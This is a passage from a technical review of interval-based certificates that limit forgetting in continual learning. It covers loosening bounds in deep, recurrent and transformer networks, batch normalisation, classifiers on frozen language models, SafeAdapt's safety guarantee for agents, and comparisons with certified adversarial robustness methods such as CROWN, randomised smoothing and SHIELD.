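The term $|m_W|\,r_h$ is the uncertainty passed on from earlier layers, $r_W\,|m_h|$ is the uncertainty from this layer's own weights, and $r_W\,r_h$ comes from the interaction of the two. In the two-input example with a radius of 0.1, these terms contribute 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03 to the first logit's radius, so most of the total of 0.48 comes from the hidden layer.

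The intervals widen quickly with depth because $|m_W|\,r_h$ ignores signs. In an ordinary weighted sum, positive and negative terms largely cancel, but the terms in this product are never negative, so they only add up. ReLU layers with $n$ inputs are commonly initialised with weights drawn with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. With 400 inputs, the average weight is about 0.056 in size, and the absolute weights feeding one unit add up to about 23. About half of the inputs are zero after ReLU and, if the intervals are narrow, also have zero radius. Each layer therefore multiplies the radius by about 11, while this initialisation keeps the outputs themselves at about the same size.

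Training changes the weights, so this is only a rough guide. But the factor grows with the square root of the number of inputs, which fits the observation by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues that the bounds loosen as a network gets wider or deeper. Wide weight intervals loosen the bounds further. A radius of 0.05 on every weight raises the sum from 23 to about 43.

The same arithmetic explains why early layers end up almost frozen. If the weights in the last layer and those five layers earlier are to contribute equally to the logits' radius, then at a factor of 11 per layer, the earlier intervals must be about 160,000 times narrower. When the last layer's weights have a radius of 0.01, the earlier weights have a radius of about $6\times10^{-8}$. A weight of typical size could then take only about 30 different values in 32-bit arithmetic, and in the usual 16-bit formats it could not change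 at all.

Interval bounds are also loose when the inputs are uncertain. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) attributes this to each ReLU, where interval propagation keeps the ends of the input and output ranges but discards the relation between input and output. The resulting bounds "often become vacuous on deep networks".

Exact calculation is not a practical alternative. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether every ReLU network in a weight box meets a requirement is complete for a class called $\forall\mathbb R$. Problems in this class ask whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, and the hardest of them are at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Polynomials arise because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. This is a worst-case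 result, so exact checks may still work for small networks.

### Batch normalisation

Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each value $z$ in a layer to

$$\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over the current batch. At test time, the network instead uses running averages collected during training. Gradient descent adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, but the running averages change with the data, and keeping the weights inside a box does not restrict them.

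Suppose batch normalisation has stored a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for a unit whose value on an old example lies in $[1,2]$ for every network in the box. With $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, normalisation leaves the value unchanged (ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$), and ReLU passes $[1,2]$ to the next layer. If a new task raises the stored mean to 3, normalisation shifts the interval to $[-2,-1]$, and ReLU turns every value in it into zero. The old certificate then no longer holds, even though every weight is still within its interval. This is why Wołczyk and colleagues left batch normalisation out of InterContiNet.

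They suggest freezing the statistics after the first task, though they did not test this. Batch normalization would then scale and shift its inputs by fixed numbers, apart from $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which can have intervals like any other weights. The guarantee would hold, but the statistics would suit only the first task's data, which could make later tasks harder to learn. A less strict option would be to give each running average its own interval and clip the average to that interval after every update. The guarantee would then cover any statistics within those intervals.

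The running averages have to be frozen as well as the weights. In PyTorch, a layer with frozen weights still updates its running averages unless the programmer also switches it to evaluation mode. A developer who trains a new classifier on a "frozen" image network could therefore invalidate the guarantee without changing any of that network's weights.

*SHIELD* (2025), which also combines intervals with a hypernetwork, does include batch normalisation. It computes one mean and one variance from the lower and upper bounds together and applies them to both. If $\gamma$ is negative, it swaps the bounds to keep them in the right order for a given set of statistics. The rule alone does not limit how the statistics change during later training.

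Layer normalisation and group normalisation, which normalises groups of channels separately, have no stored statistics. Wołczyk and colleagues planned to try both. The guarantee still holds in principle with either method, but the loose bounds on the division, described earlier, remain a problem.

### Recurrent models

A recurrent model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and updates an internal state, so processing a long text is like running a very deep network. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied when interval bounds remain useful over such long computations. They put intervals on the inputs and kept the weights fixed, but their results are also relevant to uncertain weights.

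In the simplest models they studied, each number in the state follows $h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+u_t$, where the decay $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and $u_t$ brings in new information. If the state has centre $c$ and radius $r$, its next radius is

$$r'=a^{\text{hi}}\,r+a^{\text r}\,|c|+u^{\text r},$$

where $a^{\text{hi}}$ is the highest possible decay and $a^{\text r}$ and $u^{\text r}$ are radii. This is the dense-layer formula again, but with a multiplier below 1, so old uncertainty fades. If the decay is exactly 0.9 and each step adds a radius of 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.1, however long the text.

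This form covers Mamba, a language-model design that is an alternative to transformers, as well as minGRU and one version of S4D. For these models, the recurrence adds no looseness beyond what arises within each step. In the experiments, the looseness changed by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06 as the preceding text grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens.

The limits are very loose for models whose state rotates. One example in the paper turns the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15% at each step, yet its interval box grows by 20% per step because of the wrapping effect. In trained models of this type, the calculated loss of margin was around $10^{65}$ times the true sensitivity, even without any extra text. Replacing boxes with disks, which do not grow when rotated, reduced this ratio to between 5,200 and 6,200.

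Interval bounds also failed on LSTMs and GRUs, two older recurrent designs. When the only altered token was 128 or more positions before the end of a document, the bounds certified no documents at any size of change tested.

Even the well-behaved models had loose bounds after ordinary training, with a calculated loss of margin between 508 and 178,000 times the true sensitivity. After training with an interval-based loss, it was only about twice the true value. This suggests that a network trained from the start to have tight bounds might allow much wider weight intervals. InterContiNet instead fits the centres with the ordinary loss alone. However, the models in these comparisons all had only two layers of width 64, and none was pretrained.

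Uncertain weights would loosen the bounds further. Xie and Alanwar let the decay vary independently at every step, but a fixed weight has the same value throughout a text. For example, if the decay $a$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the inputs are 1, −1 and 0, the final state is $a^2-a$, which lies in $[-0.25,-0.24]$. Step-by-step intervals give $[-0.36,-0.16]$, which is 20 times as wide. The bound is still sound, and it stays finite on long texts because the highest decay is below 1.

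### Transformers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an interval certificate for a full transformer with uncertain weights. The looseness that attention causes, described earlier, recurs in every block, and a transformer may have dozens. Transformers also add each block's input to its output, which adds the radii of the two intervals.

Several papers solve parts of the problem. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) bounds attention when the inputs vary and the weights are fixed. Given an interval for each attention score, it optimises exactly over the proportions that softmax can produce, rather than treating the proportions as unrelated. The score intervals could also come from intervals on the weights. But the method's later steps require the values to be linear functions of the block's input with known weights, so those steps would need new rules.

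*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives an error budget for transformers that run at low numerical precision. It tracks the overall size of the errors in queries, keys and values instead of an interval for each number, and it assumes limits on the size of those quantities.

*FragileFlow* (2026) sketches a bound on how far random noise in a transformer's weights can change its scores. If the scores change by at most $L$ times the length of the weight change, a prediction stays the same as long as that product is below half its margin. The paper calls this bound conservative. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so even if $L$ were 1, the bound would guarantee a prediction with a margin of 2 in a billion-weight model only for noise up to about 0.00003 per weight. $L$ would probably be far larger for a deep transformer, because it is calculated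 by multiplying bounds across layers.

For now, guarantees for transformers cover only a small part of the model, such as the classifier that InTAct protects on top of a vision transformer.

### Classifiers on frozen language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid the depth problem by keeping the language model fixed. The model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content, and a single linear layer, the head, classifies the embedding. Only the head has weight intervals, so the size of the language model doesn't affect how tight the bounds are.

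In their first experiment, on hate speech, they trained a head on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and searched for a large safe region around the head's weights. They then updated the head on each of five other collections, including tweets and a set of messages with emoji, while keeping its weights in that region. They repeated this with embedding models from five companies.

The guarantee on Jigsaw was for macro accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless comments. Macro accuracy is a sensible choice when one class is rare. If 10% of comments are hateful, a head that labels every comment harmless has 90% accuracy but 50% macro accuracy. A guaranteed minimum is therefore useful only if it is above 50%.

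The rare class also makes it harder to extend the floor to new comments, because Hoeffding's inequality requires a separate margin for each class. With 10,000 held-out comments, 1,000 of them hateful, the two margins average about 2.9 percentage points at 95% overall confidence, compared with 1.2 for ordinary accuracy.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the certified floors were non-trivial for every pair of embedding model and dataset, and often guaranteed "substantial" accuracy. They show the floors only in a graph. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly below the baseline and sometimes equal to or above it.

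The baseline is weak evidence of how much the guarantee reduces performance, though. The paper draws one reference line per dataset, from a single embedding model (M2-BERT), and describes it in one place as training with EWC and in another as unconstrained. A head on a different model might score above that line because its embeddings are better. A fairer test would compare constrained and unconstrained heads on the same embeddings.

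The second experiment updated an English sentiment classifier on reviews in other languages, labelled negative, neutral or positive. The constrained heads, using embeddings from Gemini, Voyage and OpenAI, did about as well as a Voyage head trained with EWC, and occasionally better. The floors on the English task were again non-trivial. The authors call the two experiments the first empirical evidence that such guarantees can work in practical systems built on language models.

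A short calculation suggests why these tasks suit the method. For a head with two classes, the lead of one class over the other on an embedding $x$ can change by at most

$$s(x)=\sum_i R_i\,|x_i|+R_b,$$

where $R_i$ is the combined radius of the two weights on $x_i$ and $R_b$ that of the two biases. An old answer is certified if its lead is greater than $s(x)$. The update can correct a mistake on new data only if the wrong class leads by less than $s(x)$. If $s(x)$ is about 2 for old and new texts alike, the box protects old answers with a lead above 2 but cannot fix a new mistake with a lead of 3. The method therefore works best when the old classifier is already roughly right about the new data. This is plausible for hate speech from another website, or for another language if the embedding model gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning.

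The update has more freedom when the new texts have large values in dimensions where the old texts are close to zero, because the weights on those dimensions can have wide intervals. A few look-ahead examples from the new task can help the search find these weights. In the language experiments, using look-ahead examples to decide which 85% of the weights to freeze always did at least as well as freezing none. Choosing the weights with synaptic intelligence noticeably improved both the guaranteed floor and the accuracy on new data.

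The certificate for the head holds only while the language model stays the same, because a new version from its provider may change every embedding. The certificate covers only the classifier's answers, not what a chatbot built on the same model would write.

Heads like these could be useful where testing every update is slow or expensive. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance that allows medical device developers to plan updates if they can show beforehand that the updates will be safe.

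### A safety rule for an agent

*SafeAdapt*, by Anisimov and colleagues, applies weight intervals to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The aim is to teach the agent a new task without making it unsafe on the old one.

The developer first supplies a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to an unsafe state. A state is critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The program lists every critical state with its safe actions, then searches for a large weight box in which every agent picks a safe action in every critical state. Training on the new task uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and clips the weights to the box after every step.

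An agent's choices determine which states it visits, so an updated agent may reach states that the old one never visited and that a sample could miss. Because the complete list covers every critical state, the guarantee holds wherever the agent goes in the old task, with no allowance needed for sampling error.

A state with $k$ safe actions passes the smooth test if their total probability exceeds $k/(k+1)$, which guarantees that the agent picks one of them. The fixed threshold matters because raising the total probability of safe actions does not always make an agent safer. For example, if the first two of three actions are safe, an agent with probabilities of 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 picks a safe action. With 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent picks the unsafe action.

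The algorithm uses one threshold for all states, set by the state with the most safe actions. If a critical state has three safe actions, every state must reach 3/4, even though 1/2 would be enough for states with a single safe action. A separate threshold for each state would give the same guarantee and could allow a larger box.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant makes the test easier to pass because it raises the highest probability without changing which action is most likely. The experiments appear to use factors between 10 and 1,000. The safe agent from the earlier example, which gives its only safe action a probability of 0.25, fails the original test. A factor of 10 raises that probability to 0.82, so the agent passes.

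In the main experiment, an agent must cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid without falling into holes. The holes are in different places in the new task, and the agent's input includes which task it is in. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Training on the new task | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Success, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
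| Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three methods learned the new task perfectly. With EWC, the agent stayed safe in 94% of the old task's critical states but in only 60% of its episodes there, because one bad choice on its usual route is enough to put it in a hole. A high average over states can therefore leave many episodes unsafe, which makes the box's guarantee for every state useful.

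On larger lakes with a different layout, SafeAdapt again kept every critical state safe, while EWC kept 74% of them safe on a six-by-six grid and 79% on an eight-by-eight grid. SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task fell to 0.88 on the eight-by-eight grid. This figure and its standard deviation match seven successes in eight runs, although the paper reports ten runs. A single failure doesn't show how quickly performance would fall on still larger grids.

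A second game, in which the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, shows that an agent can stay safe while getting worse at the old task. After the update, SafeAdapt's agent was still safe in every critical state, but its reward on the old task had fallen from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as without any constraint. The agents trained with the other methods were also perfectly safe in their episodes on the old task, so the certificate ruled out dangers that the agents did not meet.

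In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli address this gap with a region of weights in which every agent keeps the old task's behaviour. They test it on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Lunar Lander's positions and speeds vary continuously, so no finite list can contain all its states. A guarantee for the whole game would need intervals on the states as well as on the weights, or a margin for states outside the list.

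### What SafeAdapt assumes

The theorem requires a finite set of states and actions, at least one safe action in every critical state, and an original agent that already passes the test. The list of unsafe actions must also be complete. If the developer omits a type of hazard, the certificate remains mathematically correct but does not protect against it.

The guarantee also requires the agent to always take its most probable action. An agent that samples from its action probabilities may sometimes take an unsafe action. PPO explores this way during training, so the guarantee does not cover exploration. It also does not cover the new task, where the holes are in different places.

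These assumptions are reasonable for a small grid, where a program can generate the whole list from a simple rule, but unrealistic for a robot that sees through a camera. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible values, and someone would have to decide which actions are unsafe for each one.

### Long sequences of tasks

The language and SafeAdapt experiments each involve a single update. Over a long sequence, the box can only shrink, since every new task adds restrictions and removes none. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* acknowledges that the box may eventually lose all its volume, especially with very many tasks or very deep networks. Similarly, EWC's penalties can build up until the weights barely move, and PackNet can run out of free weights.

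How quickly the weights run out of room to move depends partly on the algorithm. Suppose every task allows a given weight to move by up to $\rho$ on either side of its trained value. Each trained value must lie inside all the earlier intervals, so no two trained values are more than $\rho$ apart. The intersection of the intervals is therefore at least $\rho$ wide, half the original width, however many tasks follow. InterContiNet's symmetric intervals have no such minimum width.

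In practice, tasks allow different radii, and the intersection of their intervals keeps the tightest limit on each side. If each task needs narrow intervals for a random 10% of the weights, about 35% of the weights still have wide intervals after 10 tasks and about 12% after 20. If the tasks depended on the same weights, more of the other weights would stay free, but the tasks would be more likely to conflict.

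There is little evidence about how many tasks a useful guarantee can last for. The longest test was InterContiNet's run of 20 tasks on CIFAR-100, but its target for guaranteed accuracy was below chance. The experiments that guaranteed accuracy well above chance used at most five tasks.

The developer can at least easily notice when the box has too little room for a new task, because the network fails to learn that task while its floors on the old tasks still hold. The developer can then stop, add a separate output layer, or use stored examples to compute a new box around different weights.

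## How does the method compare with certificates against altered inputs?

Interval bounds first became popular in deep learning as a defence against adversarial examples. These are images with carefully chosen changes that a person would hardly notice but that can make a network misclassify them. To rule them out, Gowal and colleagues kept the weights fixed and put an interval around every pixel rather than around the weights. Later work on the same problem has produced several alternatives to intervals, some of which could in principle limit forgetting too.

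### Which terms of the formula change

Under the centre-radius rule, a dense layer's output has radius

$$r_z=|m_W|\,r_h+r_W\,|m_h|+r_W\,r_h+r_b.$$

When the weights are fixed, $r_W$ and $r_b$ are zero and only $|m_W|\,r_h$ remains. The calculation starts with $r_h=\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed in any pixel, and this uncertainty propagates through each layer. When the weights are uncertain and the input is fixed, the calculation starts with $r_h=0$ and every layer adds uncertainty.

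In the two-input example network, an input radius of 0.1 gives the hidden units radii of 0.2 and 0.15. Both logits then have a radius of 0.35, so their intervals are $[1.15,1.85]$ and $[-0.85,-0.15]$, and the certified margin is 1.30. A radius of 0.1 on the weights gave a margin of 1.13.

The bounds are loose for different reasons in the two cases. With uncertain weights and a fixed input, the interval for each logit of this network is exact, as shown earlier. But when the inputs are uncertain, each one feeds every hidden unit and so occurs several times in the formula for a logit. The second input enters the first logit with a factor of −1 through one hidden unit and +1 through the other, so it cancels out. The first logit therefore equals 1.5 times the first input, and its true radius is 0.15, not the 0.35 given by interval arithmetic.

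A guarantee against weight changes does not imply one against input changes, or vice versa. For example, the margin $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is 1 when the inputs are $(1,0)$ and the weights are $(1,20)$. Changing each weight by up to 0.1 lowers the margin by at most 0.1, but changing each input by up to 0.1 can lower it by 2.1 and reverse the answer. If the inputs are instead $(1,20)$ and the weights $(1,0)$, the margin is still 1, but now the weight changes can lower it by 2.1 and the input changes by at most 0.1.

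An attacker can alter each image separately, so averaging the worst loss on each image is the right calculation for certificates against altered inputs, but it can be too pessimistic about forgetting.

A developer who wants both guarantees can put intervals on the inputs and the weights in a single pass. With a radius of 0.1 for every input and weight, the example's certified margin falls to 0.50. The margin is still positive, so every network in the box classifies every nearby input correctly.

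### Linear relaxations

CROWN and related methods reduce the dependency problem by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. Suppose the number $x$ entering a ReLU lies in $[l,u]$, with $l<0<u$. The ReLU's output is never above the line

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,(x-l),$$

which joins the two ends of its graph. For the lower limit, CROWN uses the line $x$ if $u$ is larger than $-l$, and zero otherwise.

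If $x$ lies in $[-1,3]$, the output lies between the lines $x$ and $0.75(x+1)$. If a later unit subtracts $x$ from this output, interval arithmetic gives $[0,3]-[-1,3]=[-3,4]$. The lines give a lower limit of $x-x=0$ and an upper limit of $0.75(x+1)-x=0.75-0.25x$, which is at most 1, so they recover the true range, $[0,1]$.

To bound a logit, CROWN works backwards through the network, replacing each unit with its linear bound in terms of the previous layer until only the inputs remain. Terms with opposite signs can cancel. CROWN-IBP saves time by using plain intervals for the hidden layers and this backward pass only for the output layer. The library auto_LiRPA automates such calculations. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) used it to train a ResNet-18 with CROWN-IBP.

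Uncertain weights require a further step, because a weight times an activation is not linear when both can vary. A standard inequality deals with this. Since $w-\underline w$ and $h-\underline h$ are never negative, neither is their product, so

$$wh\ \ge\ \underline w\,h+\underline h\,w-\underline w\,\underline h.$$

The right side is linear in $w$ and $h$, so the backward pass can continue, but every weight now counts as an input. InterContiNet's FashionMNIST network has 784 pixels and 475,202 weights, so the lines for ten logits would need about 4.8 million coefficients per image, instead of 7,840 for the pixels alone. Replacing the weights with intervals at each layer, and tracking only the relations between activations, would take less computation but give looser bounds.

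### Complete verification

Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness. When a ReLU's input interval contains zero, the verifier splits the problem into a case where the input is positive and a case where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation becomes exact. The verifier discards every case it can certify and splits the rest again. If 20 ReLUs have input intervals that contain zero, it may have to examine about a million cases.

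α,β-CROWN, the leading program of this kind, also optimises the slopes of the lower lines and uses multipliers to enforce the splits. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* allowed it up to 1,000 seconds per image. In one case, verifying the selected CIFAR-10 networks from a single training method took 1,311 hours. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing which networks performed best.

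Complete verification can give much higher certified accuracy than bounds that need less computation. For one published CIFAR-10 network trained to resist changes of 2/255 per colour value, it raised certified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24%. For a network trained at 8/255, the gain was less than one percentage point.

Fixing whether each ReLU is on or off leaves a linear function of the inputs when the weights are fixed, but a polynomial when they are uncertain. The verifier would therefore also have to split the weight intervals, and there are far more weights than pixels. Even at 1,000 seconds per image, the 12,000 training images of a split-MNIST task could take 139 days on one machine. It would be more realistic to run the verifier only on the images that the intervals fail to certify, which has to happen just once per task.

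### Lipschitz bounds

A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its logit vector never moves by more than $L$ times the length of the input change. The gap between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt2L$ times that length. If an image has margin $m$, no change shorter than $m/(\sqrt2L)$ can alter its classification, so given $L$, computing the certificate takes only one ordinary forward pass.

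Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid $L$, but for an ordinary network it is usually enormous, so researchers design layers whose constants cannot exceed 1. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with a billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, an earlier design with 236 million parameters had 73.3% accuracy on unaltered images (natural accuracy) and 47.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. LipNeXt did better than earlier designs on nearly every measure. With extra generated data, however, larger versions had higher natural accuracy but lower certified accuracy.

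These radii measure the length of the whole change, so they are not comparable with limits on each pixel. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a total length of 1.74, about four times 108/255.

A short calculation (not from *LipNeXt*) suggests that such networks could also suit weight guarantees. Assume that there are no biases, that the activation functions leave zero unchanged, and that every layer has a constant of at most 1 both before and after an update. Changing the layers one at a time shows that the logits move by at most

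$$\|x\|\sum_k\|\Delta W_k\|,$$

where $\|\Delta W_k\|$ is the most that the change in layer $k$'s weights can stretch a vector. Each layer adds to this total, whereas in an ordinary network interval bounds can multiply the uncertainty at every layer. The natural safe region would then be a limit on each $\|\Delta W_k\|$, not a box. A box is a poor fit, because in a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, changes of only 0.001 per weight can produce a stretch of 0.4.

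### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class has a true probability of at least $p>1/2$, the vote stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

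where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is 0.32.

The true probability is unknown, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 100 noisy copies to choose a class and 10,000 to test it, with a 0.1% chance of error per image. If the lower limit is below one half, the classifier gives no answer. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the limit is only 99.93%, so the radius cannot exceed 0.80. Using ten times as many copies would raise the maximum radius to only 0.95.

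The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and it applies to the vote rather than to the network. Every prediction also needs many passes through the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which aims to reduce the computation smoothing needs, still reports tests with 10,000 to 100,000 samples. However, smoothing works with large networks. A noise-based method in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) had 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75. On ImageNet, a far larger set of photographs, it had 32.7% at a radius of 1.5.

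The noise could also be added to the weights, since the theorem holds for any function of a noisy vector. The result of a vote over noisy networks would then stay the same under any later change to the weights shorter than $R$. But $R$ limits the combined change to all the weights. Suppose a network with 475,202 weights tolerates noise of 0.01 on each one. With 10,000 samples, $R$ is at most 0.032, so if all the weights change by the same amount, each can move by at most about 0.00005.

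### Why loose bounds often train better

Tighter bounds often give worse results when used for training, even though they certify more images on a network that is already trained. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five kinds of bound. They measured tightness by how much each method could certify on an ordinary, fixed network.

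| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, without the usual switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The problem must lie in the optimisation. hBox, which tracks some relations between units, is strictly tighter than IBP, so on any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. A perfect optimiser would therefore do at least as well with hBox as with IBP.

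Jovanović and colleagues point to two properties, both absent from IBP, that make the tighter bounds hard to optimise. Some of these bounds are discontinuous. For example, CROWN's lower line for a ReLU is zero when the input lies in $[-1,0.99]$ but $x$ when the interval is $[-1,1.01]$. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the lower limit at $x=-1$ jump from 0 to −1, and the gradient doesn't reflect this jump. Other bounds depend on the weights in a more complicated way, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby.

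This explanation applies only partly to weight boxes. Certified training changes the weights until the bounds become tight. InterContiNet and the LID method instead fit a box around a network after ordinary training, which is closer to the case where tighter bounds certify more. Their searches still follow gradients, so sudden jumps could cause trouble, but IBP's success in certified training is not a good reason to expect it to be the best bound for finding weight boxes too.

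### What interval training does to a network

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, analysed how such training tightens the bounds. They started with networks that have no activation functions. If the weight matrices are $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and every input has radius $\varepsilon$, the true output radii and the interval radii are

$$|W_L\cdots W_1|\,\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |W_L|\cdots|W_1|\,\varepsilon.$$

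Positive and negative terms can cancel only on the left side. The tightness is the ratio of the left side to the right, and it equals 1 when the intervals are exact. In the example network, where all ReLUs are active, the tightness is $0.15/0.35\approx0.43$ for the first logit and 0.71 for the second.

In a randomly initialised network, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. Training with IBP raises tightness almost to 1. For two layers, the intervals are exact only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so none cancel. This is a severe restriction. If both layers are 10 by 10 and no weight is zero, only 19 of the combined matrix's 100 signs can be chosen freely.

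That helps explain why interval-trained networks lose so much natural accuracy. Mao and colleagues also found that robustness does not require tightness close to 1. Methods that pass smaller boxes through the network tighten it less and perform better. Certified accuracy improved with network width but not with depth.

Like Xie and Alanwar's results on recurrent models, this analysis suggests that interval training could allow wider weight intervals, but the network would probably be less accurate from the start.

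Interval training has theoretical limits too. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certified by IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but this does not mean that training will find them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, proved that training a very wide two-layer network reaches zero certified error with high probability if the input radius is small enough. Other things being equal, the largest radius they allow shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube of the number of training examples. The theorem does not cover larger radii, however wide the network is.

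### Current accuracy

The best interval methods now mix certified training with training on adversarial examples. SABR passes a small box around an adversarial example through the network instead of the full box. MTL-IBP adds the loss on an adversarial example to the interval loss. SABR's training loss is not a sound bound, but the certificates are still valid because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

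The table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* lists configurations from its own search, and the table uses the one with the highest certified accuracy for each method. The radius is the largest change allowed to each pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Radius | Plain IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
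|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.5 / 94.0 | 98.8 / 93.6 | 98.7 / 93.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 32.1 / 21.6 | 40.6 / 28.9 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

These networks have seven layers, and ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. CTBench, a benchmark from 2025, had reported 78.8% natural and 64.4% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP at 2/255, so the recent gain there is small. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly changed since 2021, when plain IBP reached 35.0%.

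Even these figures are slightly too high, because the researchers followed the field's custom of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results at 2/255 were always worse. In the same paper's comparison, tuning raised the natural accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, by several points at 2/255 and also increased the number of images it certified.

The 64.5% figure is still far more informative than InterContiNet's target of at most 10% on the same photographs. Intervals can evidently remain useful through seven layers if training adapts the weights to them. But certifying against altered inputs is easier in one respect, because the uncertainty enters only once, as a change of less than 0.01 per pixel.

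### SHIELD: altered inputs in continual learning

*SHIELD* trains a network on a sequence of tasks while defending it against altered inputs. Like HyperInterval, it uses a hypernetwork, but it gives each task a single embedding and puts the intervals around the images. The interval radius starts at zero and grows to its target by the middle of training on each task, while the weight on the interval loss increases.

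It also trains on blends of two images. If a blend takes a share $\lambda$ from one image and the rest from the other, the box around it has radius $|2\lambda-1|\,\varepsilon$. The radius is 40% of $\varepsilon$ for a 70:30 blend and zero for an equal blend. The smaller boxes keep the bounds tighter, and the blends push the boundary between classes away from real images.

SHIELD limits forgetting only by penalising changes in the weights that the hypernetwork produces for old tasks. Its theorem states that an old image stays certified if later training changes its logits by no more than half its certified margin. But the theorem measures this change at the unaltered image, which is not enough to guarantee that the image stays certified.

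The theorem would need a limit on the change over the whole input box, as a small counterexample shows. Suppose the input is 0, alterations can move it anywhere from −1 to 1, and the logits are always 1 and −1, so the certified margin is 2. An update then changes the first logit to $1-5x$. The logits at $x=0$ stay the same, so the theorem's condition holds, but at $x=1$ the first logit is −4, which is below the second, and the answer is wrong.

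The paper reports that 95.6% to 99.0% of the initially certified images on three benchmarks met the condition after the last task. Meeting the condition does not guarantee that an image was still certified. Recomputing the intervals with the final network shows whether it was, and the paper plots the resulting verified accuracy, which was close to ordinary accuracy. This check is valid for those images after training, but it does not limit in advance what later training can do.

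The main results give accuracy under attack, which is weaker evidence than certified accuracy. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, accuracy under attack is never below certified accuracy for the same set of changes, because an attack can miss a harmful change. The table compares SHIELD, trained on blended images, with Double Gradient Projection (DGP). DGP was the strongest earlier method on these benchmarks under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The figures are percentages averaged over all tasks, and the network is given the task each image belongs to.

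| Dataset | DGP, unaltered | DGP, attacked | SHIELD, unaltered | SHIELD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 98.1 | 81.6 | 98.3 | 82.9 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 36.6 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
| Split miniImageNet | 44.8 | 32.1 | 62.7 | 57.9 |

The gains on photographs are large, but much of the resistance to forgetting comes from the hypernetwork. When the researchers replaced it with EWC and kept the interval training, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell from 67.5% to 16.0%. SHIELD's accuracy is also much lower when it has to identify the task itself, at 23.1% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images and 15.2% under attack.

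### The methods side by side

The last column below lists the largest networks for which the sources discussed here report useful certificates. The amounts of computation are for certifying one example, unless stated otherwise.

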